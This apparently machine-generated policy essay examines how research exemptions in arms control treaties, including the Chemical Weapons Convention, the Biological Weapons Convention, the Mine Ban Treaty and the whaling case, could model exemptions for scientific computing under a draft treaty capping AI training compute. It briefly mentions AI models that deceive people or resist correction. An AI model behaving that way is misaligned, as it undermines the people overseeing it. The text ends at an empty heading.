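# Research and small-scale exemptions in arms control treaties as models for exempting scientific computing

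## What a research exemption does, and the AI agreement it would sit in

An exemption in an arms control treaty permits a limited amount of an activity the treaty otherwise bans or restricts. Negotiators write exemptions because the substances, machines and skills behind most weapons also have peaceful uses. A ban on nerve agents broad enough to stop an army from stockpiling them would also stop a laboratory that needs a few grams to test gas masks and antidotes. Some research reactors burn uranium enriched far enough for a bomb, and hospitals depend on the isotopes these reactors make. If a treaty banned only the weapon itself, a state could describe a secret weapons programme as medicine or defence, and inspectors would have no right to look. Several treaties therefore keep the ban broad but allow some of the activity in limited amounts and under supervision. The Chemical Weapons Convention,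 in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into tiers and allows small quantities even from the strictest tier for research, medicine and protection.

An agreement to limit the training of AI would face the same difficulty. Scientists simulate climates and molecules, analyse telescope data, and train their own models on proteins or weather records using the same kind of chips that train chatbots. No such agreement is in force, so any account of its exemptions has to start from proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted treaty articles, with specific numbers, for a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI a threat to human survival.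 The draft is useful even to readers who do not share that view, because it sets out specific rules from which research could be exempted.

### Exemption, threshold and scope

A laboratory's work can be lawful under a treaty without an exemption if it lies outside the treaty's scope or falls below a threshold. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. The treaty therefore did not require states to get permission for such tests or explain them to its other parties. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, so a test of 100 kilotons was lawful whatever its purpose.

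An exempted activity still falls within the scope of the ban. The exemption lifts the ban for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount, and on conditions, which usually include a declaration (a state's formal report of what it holds, did or plans to do) and some form of inspection. If a laboratory breaks the conditions, the ban applies again.

The choice between a threshold and an exemption affects how much inspectors know. Nobody has to file anything for work below a threshold, so inspectors learn nothing about that work and cannot tell whether fifty small projects are really one large one. An exemption requires scientists to accept paperwork and intrusion, but it gives inspectors a named site, a stated plan and a baseline for detecting changes. It makes sense to use a threshold for work that is harmless in any amount a person could plausibly carry out beneath it, and to keep exemptions for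 work that would worry the other parties if they came across it unannounced.

### How to measure a training run

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers that may have a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.71. An AI model consists largely of such numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so the total number of operations is a rough measure of the size of a training run. These totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP, also written as 1e24, is a one followed by 24 zeros.

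Scher and colleagues define a training run as one continuous or resumed process that sets or changes a model's weights. This covers pre-training, which builds a model from scratch on large datasets, as well as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches for good settings, provided that they update the weights. Running a finished model does not count as training because it leaves the weights unchanged. Simulating a galaxy or a storm does not count either, however many operations it takes.

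FLOP measure an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The usual reference point for speed is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, which the draft puts at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A collection of chips whose combined speed is ten times that counts as ten H100-equivalents, whatever their make or age.

The size of a run is its speed multiplied by its duration. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster 8-bit format and do useful work half of the time. On an H100 these assumptions roughly cancel out, leaving about 989 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A machine with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days. This is why a scientific computing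 centre is a serious concern for such an agreement, even if nobody there is interested in developing chatbots.

### The draft agreement

The draft combines limits on training with limits on where chips may stand.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report and no approval |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
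| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Post-training means further training of a model after pre-training, and the draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement. The authors estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, so a treaty could not recall them. The lower limit on post-training is meant to keep people from improving these models much. It would also apply to scientists, so a group adapting an existing open model to chemistry would face a compute limit ten times lower than a group training one from scratch.

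Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the 2025 frontier (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train). They left this margin partly because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability.

For a training run between the two thresholds, the government must report the run before it starts and provide all the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP, and supervised access to all the training data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can require changes. The laboratory may use only methods on a whitelist maintained by the agreement's expert staff, the Coalition Technical Body, which can also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. These rules would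 apply even to fairly small projects, such as two weeks of training on sixteen H100s, which uses about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP.

The chip rule is broader still, applying to any group of AI chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents that are housed together, share fast network links or work on one job. The draft's examples include three eight-chip servers in one building, and every supercomputer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend but many university departments would. Governments would have 120 days to register every such group and move it into declared facilities, after which they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a larger centre and use them remotely.

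A climate simulation is not a training run, so it needs no exemption from the training ban. But the chip rule covers the supercomputer that runs it, and the operators would have to satisfy inspectors that they are running a simulation rather than training a model. Scher and colleagues also ask governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside ordinary processors, because a mixed facility is harder to check. Scientific machines commonly use both, and they concede that the inconvenience of separating them might outweigh the gain.

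The draft would apply different rules to different parts of one research centre's work. Its simulations would be lawful but monitored, and its small models would be unrestricted. Its medium-sized models would first need two foreign signatures, or one if the centre is American or Chinese. Anything above 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exemption.

### The exemption clause

The draft covers exemptions in one short paragraph of its article on training. The Coalition Technical Body may grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can either allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto an exemption.

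A sister version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The purposes and the two forms are the same there, but under its *Article IV* an exemption requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. That council is also a different body, with five members from the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected by the parties.

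The two procedures have different weaknesses. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an exemption stands once the experts grant it, unless the United States or China objects. This is quick when the two countries are on good terms, but when they aren't, either can block exemptions for the other's hospitals and laboratories for reasons unrelated to AI. A country outside the council also has no vote on its own application. In the web version, no single state has a veto, because blocking a grant takes six members. But ten governments must actively agree to each exemption, even one for a model that reads X-rays. Neither procedure looks suited to a steady flow of ordinary scientific requests. Both would work better if the council approved a whole class of work once, with limits, and left individual cases to the staff.

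The presumption of approval would also add much less to the web text than it could to the text by Scher and colleagues. Under the web text, thirty days of silence from the inspecting agency already counts as approval for a medium-sized run, although the agency may extend the period as often as it likes. Scher and colleagues' text refuses a run by default until two inspectors sign, but they do not explain how a presumption would bind inspectors who have an explicit right to withhold approval. Their whitelist also governs all training above 10²² FLOP, and the article makes no exception for exempt runs, so a medical team with permission to exceed the ban might still be unable to use a new method.

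The two versions also differ on confidentiality, which may affect whether anyone applies for medical work at all. In the web version, the agency keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments to support those governments' own checks, with access logs and safeguards against copying the data.

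Both versions leave most of the substance open. They don't specify whether the state, the university or the company that owns the chips should apply. They set no limit on the compute used in an exempt run, so an exemption for "medical technology" could in principle cover 10²⁷ FLOP. The chip rule would put any large run in a monitored facility, but neither version ties the exemption to a particular facility or gives it an end date. They also don't cover what may happen to the finished model. This worries me less for a model that only reads X-rays than for a large language model trained on medical text, which could probably do a good deal besides medicine.

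These gaps could have serious consequences because, elsewhere in the text, any AI development that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence. If a weather service without an exemption trained a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its government could face sanctions or, if it persisted, action by other parties to disable the chips.

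Scher and colleagues offer only an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later. But they argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, yet their exemption clause contains no number and depends on the word "safe". The precedents they list for the training article (the 150-kiloton test limit, the warship tonnage limits of 1922, the warhead ceilings of 1991) are all caps, and none shows how to let a limited amount of a banned activity continue.

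### The politics in late 2026

Nothing in the diplomacy of late 2026 comes close to such a text. In September, President Donald Trump and leading technology companies agreed to a voluntary White House accord, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI the same month, as part of their trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi Jinping also met in Shenzhen that month and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the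 talks records this, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of a global system of AI governance, as Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will does not yet exist, and propose building towards their agreement in stages.

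### The questions for a drafter

Turning the one-paragraph clause into a working exemption for scientific computing would require answering the following questions, roughly in this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What is the exempt activity, and what could an inspector observe that distinguishes it from training a general-purpose model?
2. At which registered facilities may it take place, and how much computation may each facility and each country use?
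3. How do small amounts add up? A hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP come to almost 10²⁴, and every one of them is free under the draft.
4. If a single run has to exceed the ban, what may observers see and measure before, during and after it?
5. How can inspectors check a shared machine that runs thousands of different jobs throughout the year?
6. When an operator claims to need more than the limit, who tests the claim, and could a smaller or less dangerous method do the same scientific work?
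7. Who may tighten, suspend or end the exemption, on what evidence, and how quickly?

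## Defining the exempt activity

A drafter can define exempt scientific computing by its purpose, user or method. A purpose rule might exempt any training run meant to predict how proteins behave. A user rule might exempt any model that a university or weather service trains. A method rule would depend on technical features of the run, such as its data, the amount of computation and the kind of output the model can produce.

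An exemption can be defined by purpose, user or method, and the choice determines what inspectors have to establish. Under a purpose rule, they must establish why a laboratory is doing the work, mostly from documents and interviews that the laboratory supplies. Under a user rule, they check a name against a list. This is quick, but it doesn't show what the machine is computing, and outsiders may be working through an exempt institution's account. Under a method rule, they examine the code, the data and the chip logs, which are direct evidence about the run, although clever engineers may still get a dangerous model out of a run that has all the approved features.

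Arms control has relied heavily on purpose, so there is a record of how such rules hold up.

### Germs and toxins: a purpose rule with no number

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. It does not list banned organisms. The convention allows a company to grow a strain of anthrax for vaccines but forbids an army from growing the same strain to fill bombs. Because the purpose is part of what defines the banned item, nobody has to apply to an outside body for an exemption.

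The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed at successive review conferences that Article I covers organisms made with techniques unknown in 1972, when the convention opened for signature. An AI agreement would also need wording that covers later techniques, since a list of forbidden training methods could be out of date within a year.

The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to enforce. A government that thinks its neighbour is growing too much anthrax has no permitted quantity to compare the amount with and no inspectorate to send. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Enforcement now relies on a small support office in Geneva, annual declarations that many parties never file, and a right to complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made such a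 complaint in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its proposal to investigate.

The Soviet Union exploited this weakness on a huge scale. It signed the convention and then built up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Inspectors might have struggled to prove a violation even inside the buildings, because a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for weapons.

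Purpose rules also cause trouble between governments that may be acting in good faith. In 2001 reporters at The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. American officials called this defence, but critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons designed to deliver germs, and that a working bomblet is such a weapon whatever its builders hope to learn. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty avoids part of this problem by excluding weapons development from "peaceful application".

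A computing clause modelled on Article I would exempt training "of types and in amounts" with a scientific justification. The limit on amounts would be less restrictive than it is in biology. A country's population sets a rough upper limit on how much vaccine it needs, so 20,000 litres of anthrax culture would be hard to justify. The computation needed to understand proteins has no similar limit, so a team can nearly always argue, perhaps correctly, that a bigger model might be more accurate.

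### Mines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999, allows a narrower range of purposes and adds a standard for quantity. Article 3 lets a state keep or transfer anti-personnel mines to develop and teach methods of finding, clearing and destroying them. Deminers need real mines to test detectors, for example. The number must not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Each party must report every year the number and types of mines it keeps and the institutions that hold them.

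Each government decides its own minimum number of mines, and the numbers have varied enormously. In the mid-2000s Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign behind the treaty, counted around 70 states that together kept more than 200,000 mines. Turkey and Bangladesh each reported well over 10,000 for years, and Finland reported 16,500 after joining in 2012, while many other parties kept a few hundred or none. During the negotiations several governments said they understood the minimum to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but the treaty's text doesn't include that understanding.

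The annual figures have still been useful. Training in mine destruction uses up mines, so a state that conducts it should report a falling stock or new transfers. Landmine Monitor noticed that some states reported the same number year after year and asked whether they were using the mines at all. In 2005 the parties adopted a voluntary form for explaining what the mines were for. Several governments later destroyed mines they had once called necessary, which suggests that the first figures were considerably inflated.

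For computing, it is useful to compare what an operator requested with what it used. If a centre reserves 10²⁵ FLOP a year for exempt training and uses 10²³, somebody should ask why it needs the rest. One advantage is that unused computing time can't be stored, whereas unused mines can be laid later, for instance by a country that leaves the treaty, as Finland did in January 2026. But the chips remain, so a generous exemption could still justify a much larger machine than the science requires.

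### The whaling judgment

The most thorough examination of a claimed scientific purpose comes from outside arms control. Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) lets a government issue permits to kill as many whales as it thinks fit "for purposes of scientific research". After a moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan kept hunting in the Antarctic under such permits and sold the meat. Australia challenged this at the International Court of Justice in 2010, and in March 2014 the court ruled, twelve to four, that the permits for Japan's then-current programme, JARPA II, did not fall under Article VIII.

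The judges asked whether the design and execution of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, a question they could answer largely from Japan's research plan. They didn't try to define scientific research, although Australia had offered a definition. They also set aside the private motives of Japanese officials and held that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme.

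The plan called for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. An earlier programme had taken roughly 400 minke whales a year, and the court found the aims of the two programmes too similar to explain the doubling. Japanese scientists had calculated a range of possible sample sizes for each thing they wanted to measure, but the plan gave little reason for choosing sizes near 850. The judges also found that 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year were too few to give the accuracy the plan required.

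The hunt also fell far short of the plan. Over seven seasons the ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in some seasons they caught only a fraction of the minke target. Japan blamed protesters' ships, among other things, but it didn't revise its aims or sample sizes, as researchers who had lost most of their data would be expected to do. It also couldn't show that it had seriously studied whether non-lethal methods would work. The programme killed about 3,600 minke whales, and the court counted two peer-reviewed papers based on the resulting data.

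An AI inspectorate could examine a training run in the same way. It could ask whether the team derived the model's size from the scientific question or picked a size and then looked for a question, and whether the team tried a smaller model first. It could also check whether the run in the logs matches the run in the application, and whether earlier exempt runs produced any science. Inspectors would not need to discover anyone's real intentions, and a team doing honest work should already have most of the answers. Inspectors could have taken much the same approach to Iran's claim that it needed 20 percent enriched uranium as reactor fuel.

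The case took nearly four years, and the hunting continued throughout. The court could still order Japan to stop killing whales, but no court could make a government give up every copy of a finished model's weights once it had copied them to a hidden machine. A treaty on training would therefore have to apply the test before the run. It would also have to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt. Judge Hisashi Owada argued in dissent that the court had gone too far in judging the merits of a programme that the convention left to Japan's discretion. A government can also pass a design test by improving its design. Japan replaced JARPA II with a programme of 333 minke whales a year, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

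### Research exemptions in AI law

Existing AI laws regulate products and disclosure and don't cap training, so their research exemptions have been easier to define. The European Union's AI Act has two. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

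Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed for the "sole" purpose of scientific research, and the word "sole" makes the rule strict. A hospital that trains a model for a study and then uses it to treat patients loses the exemption. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before release, so a commercial developer benefits from it as much as a university does. This makes sense in product law, where most of the harm comes once people use the product. In a treaty that limits training, the same rule would exempt the training the treaty is meant to limit, because every frontier model is an unreleased research project for its first months. Neither exemption requires researchers to declare what they are doing.

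The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also contain something close to a method rule. As a rough indication, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude models whose task is too narrow, such as modelling weather patterns, even above that amount of computation. An official could check most of this from the model and its training records.

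New York's RAISE Act bases its research exemption on who the user is. The governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and companies that only use or build on other developers' models fall outside the act. Operations used in later modifications count towards the total, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also exempts the Empire AI Consortium and Institute,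 which runs shared computing for the state's universities. California's otherwise similar law has no such exemption.

This exemption has little effect in New York, because a university with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, on the draft treaty's assumptions about chip speed. The same wording would have a large effect in an agreement that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Any accredited university could exceed that limit many times over, and a company that wanted to do so would only have to find a university willing to call the project joint research. The phrase "engaged in academic research" adds a purpose test, which might stop the crudest of these arrangements if someone applied it.

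An American export rule in effect since November 2026 depends on who uses the computing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company, in China and some other countries. The threshold is 12 million units, or about 760 H100s, of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. Officials have to trace who owns the customer but don't need to know whether it is modelling storms or training a chatbot. The rule is therefore practical for export control but nearly useless for distinguishing one kind of computing from another.

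### Sorting work that makes AI more capable

In November 2026 several researchers proposed rules that would slow AI companies down by limiting how much of their computing goes into improving AI. Such a rule requires sorting every computing job at a company into work that improves AI and work that doesn't, so these proposals contain some of the most detailed published thinking on the kind of boundary a scientific exemption needs.

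In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count computing as "capabilities" work if it has any positive effect on what AI systems can do. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using finished models to help with any of these. Work that makes AI both safer and more capable also counts. The classification depends on the work's effects, regardless of who the researchers are or what they intended.

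The company would log each job with its owner, chip type, running time, code and datasets, and a record of any further jobs or AI agents it started. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks the company would publish each category's share of its computing, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the proposal's illustration, 64 percent of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research. The company would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities group, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. A scientific exemption could use this random selection almost unchanged, because a cheater can't know in advance which projects it will have to describe.

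Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Conversations with customers count as customer service, but some later become training data, which the proposal tracks separately. A company's internal use of its own models is also hard to classify, since the same model may help with both a safety test and a new training method. Dean and Larsen think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from computing on the permitted side. That seems right, and a good way for drafters to test a definition is to assume that a hostile team has the whole exempt allowance and ask what it could build.

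Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6 percent even then. In their blog post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) cautioned that they were not very confident in any of its details. An error of 6 percent is tolerable if the company's target is to cut capabilities work from 64 percent of its computing to about 20, but it may not be under a ban with an absolute threshold. If 6 percent of a public machine with 1,000 H100-equivalents were put in the wrong category, those 60 chips could take a single hidden run past 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half months, and the same percentage error on a larger machine would hide more chips.

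Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition under which limiting the listed activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to escape the limit. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given job. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining computing for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models. In doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than allow harmful work, and they care little about how the definition treats jobs that need hardly any computation.

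Restricting doubtful cases makes sense for a large AI company, which is slowed only a little when a classifier wrongly restricts one of its jobs, but a research group may lose its only project. If a treaty restricts doubtful scientific work, it should also give the group a quick way to contest the decision. Otherwise the restrictions will mainly harm people who were never going to build a frontier model. Exempting small jobs is easier to apply to scientific computing, provided that somebody adds them up.

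Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that an auditor must confirm both that the visible computing is doing what the company claims and that no other computing is hidden elsewhere. A definition of the exempt activity, however precise, helps only with the first task. Companies have begun to disclose how they use their computing voluntarily. One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

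### A protein model on a public supercomputer

Some scientific models are already large enough to need an exemption. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just above the draft treaty's threshold for banned training. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, took about twice as much. Weather models have taken much less. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 32 of Google's own chips for about four weeks, which comes to roughly 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. That is close to the level at which the draft first requires a report.

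Suppose a university team wants to predict how mutations change the behaviour of enzymes. It plans to train a protein model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a public supercomputer with 1,000 H100-equivalents. The run would take a little over three weeks.

A purpose rule would probably allow the run, and the whaling judgment offers a way to examine it. The team could train a series of smaller models and show how accuracy improves with computation. If the curve flattens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the case for a larger run is weak. This is a fair test of whether the run makes sense as biology, but it can't show that biology is the run's only purpose. Software that keeps 1,000 chips busy on one protein model, and the experience of the people who wrote it, will also help with a language model. A strict European-style "sole purpose" rule would also cause difficulty if the university later licensed the model to a drug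 company.

A user rule modelled on New York's would exempt the university without any review of its protein model. The university could claim the same exemption for a chatbot, as long as the chatbot was academic research. EvolutionaryScale would need permission to train an identical protein model because it is a company, a distinction that seems unlikely to protect anyone.

Dean and Larsen's effects test might well classify the run as restricted. Protein models and chatbots often share the transformer architecture, so a training technique discovered on one may improve the other. If the run is restricted, a company with a capabilities budget would have to use some of it to train the model, and under a ban nobody would train it.

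A rule that defines the exempt activity by its method gives inspectors the most to check. Proteins, for example, are chains built mainly from 20 kinds of amino acid, which biologists write as letters. A protein model's inputs and outputs are those letters, along with codes for shape and function. Inspectors can see from the model's list of symbols that it has no ordinary way to produce an English sentence or a computer program. They can also compare the training data with public protein databases.

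The list of symbols is not enough by itself. Twenty letters can encode any text, since two amino acids in a row give 400 combinations. A cheat could translate books into imaginary proteins, train a language model on them, and translate its answers back. Inspectors would have to draw sequences at random from the data that the machine actually used and check that they resemble real proteins. If one sequence in a hundred were disguised text, a random sample of 500 would include at least one disguised sequence more than 99 percent of the time. The check is harder for proteins known only from DNA in soil or seawater, because many of them match nothing in the databases. But real proteins have statistical patterns that encoded English would probably lack.

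Some computation-based definitions also fail to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one and gets much of its ability with far less computation. Before the governor signed the RAISE Act amendments, the National Law Review reported that the definition of a frontier model extends to models made this way. A scientific exemption needs a similar provision, or a team could train an existing language model on a large amount of protein data and claim the exemption by calling the result a protein model.

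These points favour a definition based on method, with the other two tests as conditions. An exempt run could train a model from scratch, or from another exempt model, on listed kinds of scientific data, and the model's output could not include ordinary language or computer code. A named institution would answer for the run, and reviewers would check beforehand that its size is reasonable for its stated aim. An exempt protein model that designs enzymes may still help somebody design a toxin, and the negotiators would have to decide whether to deal with that danger here or leave it to rules on biology.

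The definition would also exclude some good science. Suppose the same team wants to add the text of a million research papers, so that biologists can ask the model questions in plain English. The purpose and the institution would be the same, and proteins might still make up most of the data. But the model would also be learning to read, explain and perhaps reason about almost anything in those papers, and inspectors would have no clear way to tell how much of that was biology. Under a method rule, the team would have to keep the text model separate and apply for it as an ordinary training run.

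## Limiting place and quantity: the Chemical Weapons Convention

With a good definition, inspectors can tell which training runs qualify for an exemption, but a laboratory could still train a hundred very large protein models on a machine that no inspector has seen. The same problem arises with the most dangerous substances covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty permits work for peaceful and protective purposes, but it also limits how much of these substances a state may make, where, and with what equipment.

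These substances are the Schedule 1 chemicals, the convention's most strictly controlled class, which have little or no use outside weapons. They include sarin, VX and mustard gas, along with a few substances that have peaceful uses. One of the nitrogen mustards is an old cancer drug, and food laboratories use saxitoxin, a poison that builds up in shellfish, to calibrate their safety tests. The rules for work with Schedule 1 chemicals are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, available in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

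### Four purposes and one tonne

Under Part VI a state may make, acquire, keep, transfer or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means defence against chemical weapons. The state must keep to types and quantities that it can justify for these purposes, which is much the same test as in the Biological Weapons Convention. The country as a whole may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year, counting what it makes, imports and withdraws from old weapons stocks.

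Each limit prevents something the other would allow. With only the limit on holdings, a state could make a tonne, use it up (or claim to) and make another the next month, which would keep a production crew in constant practice. A state bound only by the annual limit could accumulate twenty tonnes in twenty years.

Governments approve their own facilities within limits that the treaty sets for everyone, and no outside body votes on the decision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, publishes the names of the states that plan such work. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24, including Iran, Pakistan, China and the United States, and none of them needed the others' consent. In the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, either the United States or China could veto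 an exemption for a hospital. A better clause would set the amounts, places and conditions in the treaty text and let any party that meets them go ahead.

A yearly cap in FLOP would be a simple equivalent of the convention's limit on acquisition. Computing time can't be stored, so a limit on holdings would have to apply to chips, for example by capping the total H100-equivalents that a country sets aside for exempt training. Capping the number of finished models would be less useful, because a model isn't used up the way nerve agent is when a laboratory tests a mask, and anyone who holds the model can copy it.

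The convention's practice of counting every route of acquisition would be worth keeping in an exemption for scientific computing. A country that trains a model on rented machines abroad, or continues training one that a partner has half finished, gains as much as if it had used its own chips.

The one-tonne limit is also the same for every state, whatever its size. That causes no trouble in chemistry because no country's research needs anything close to a tonne. A uniform national limit on computing would either give Malta far more than it needs or cut American scientific computing to a fraction of its present size. Negotiators would probably have to scale the limit to population or existing machines, and each country would favour whichever measure gave it more.

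### From 100 grams to a tonne

Below the national ceiling, Part VI sorts producers by size and purpose.

| Where the work takes place | Permitted purposes | Most it may make | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | None |
| Larger facilities, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
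| One additional facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| One single small-scale facility | All four | Up to the national tonne | Yes, with limits on equipment |

The single small-scale facility is the normal place for production, and the other three are exceptions. "Small" refers to the facility's equipment, since the facility is allowed to produce far more than the others.

States must declare production for protective purposes, however small the quantity. An army laboratory that wants to synthesise one gram of sarin to test a detector must do so at one of the two sites open to protective production. This is probably because people who study how a nerve agent spreads and gets through clothing, in order to stop it, learn much of what an attacker would want to know.

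In computing, the closest match to protective work is research on general-purpose AI itself, including safety research. Some researchers train small chatbots to find out how they deceive people or resist correction. This work may serve the agreement's aims better than any weather model, but it also teaches people the most about building what the agreement bans. A drafter who followed the convention would let a biology group train small models without reporting them, but would require reports for language models at a much lower size. The burden would fall partly on teaching. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 10²¹ FLOP to train, and students now rebuild its smaller versions as an exercise. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP for unreported language models would exempt only some of these exercises.

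The amounts in Part VI rise by factors of 100, from 100 grams to 10 kilograms to a tonne. By coincidence, the AI draft's two thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, are also a factor of 100 apart. If 100 grams corresponds to 10²² FLOP, then 10 kilograms corresponds to 10²⁴ and a tonne to 10²⁶, but it would be a mistake to rely much on this comparison.

The chemical limits cover a year's production, while the AI draft's limits cover a single run. A laboratory that makes 90 grams in March must stay under 10 grams for the rest of the year, but one that finishes a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP can start another the next morning.

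How a total is divided also matters more for computing than for nerve agent. A tonne of nerve agent is roughly as dangerous as ten thousand portions of 100 grams. A national allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP is fairly harmless if scientists use it for ten thousand small weather models, but a single model that used it all would be at a hundred times the ban's threshold and at the level where New York's RAISE Act starts to treat developers as frontier developers. An exemption for computing therefore needs a cap on each run as well as an annual total. The convention has no explicit cap on a batch of nerve agent, although its limit on the size of vessels has a similar effect.

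### Objections to the numbers

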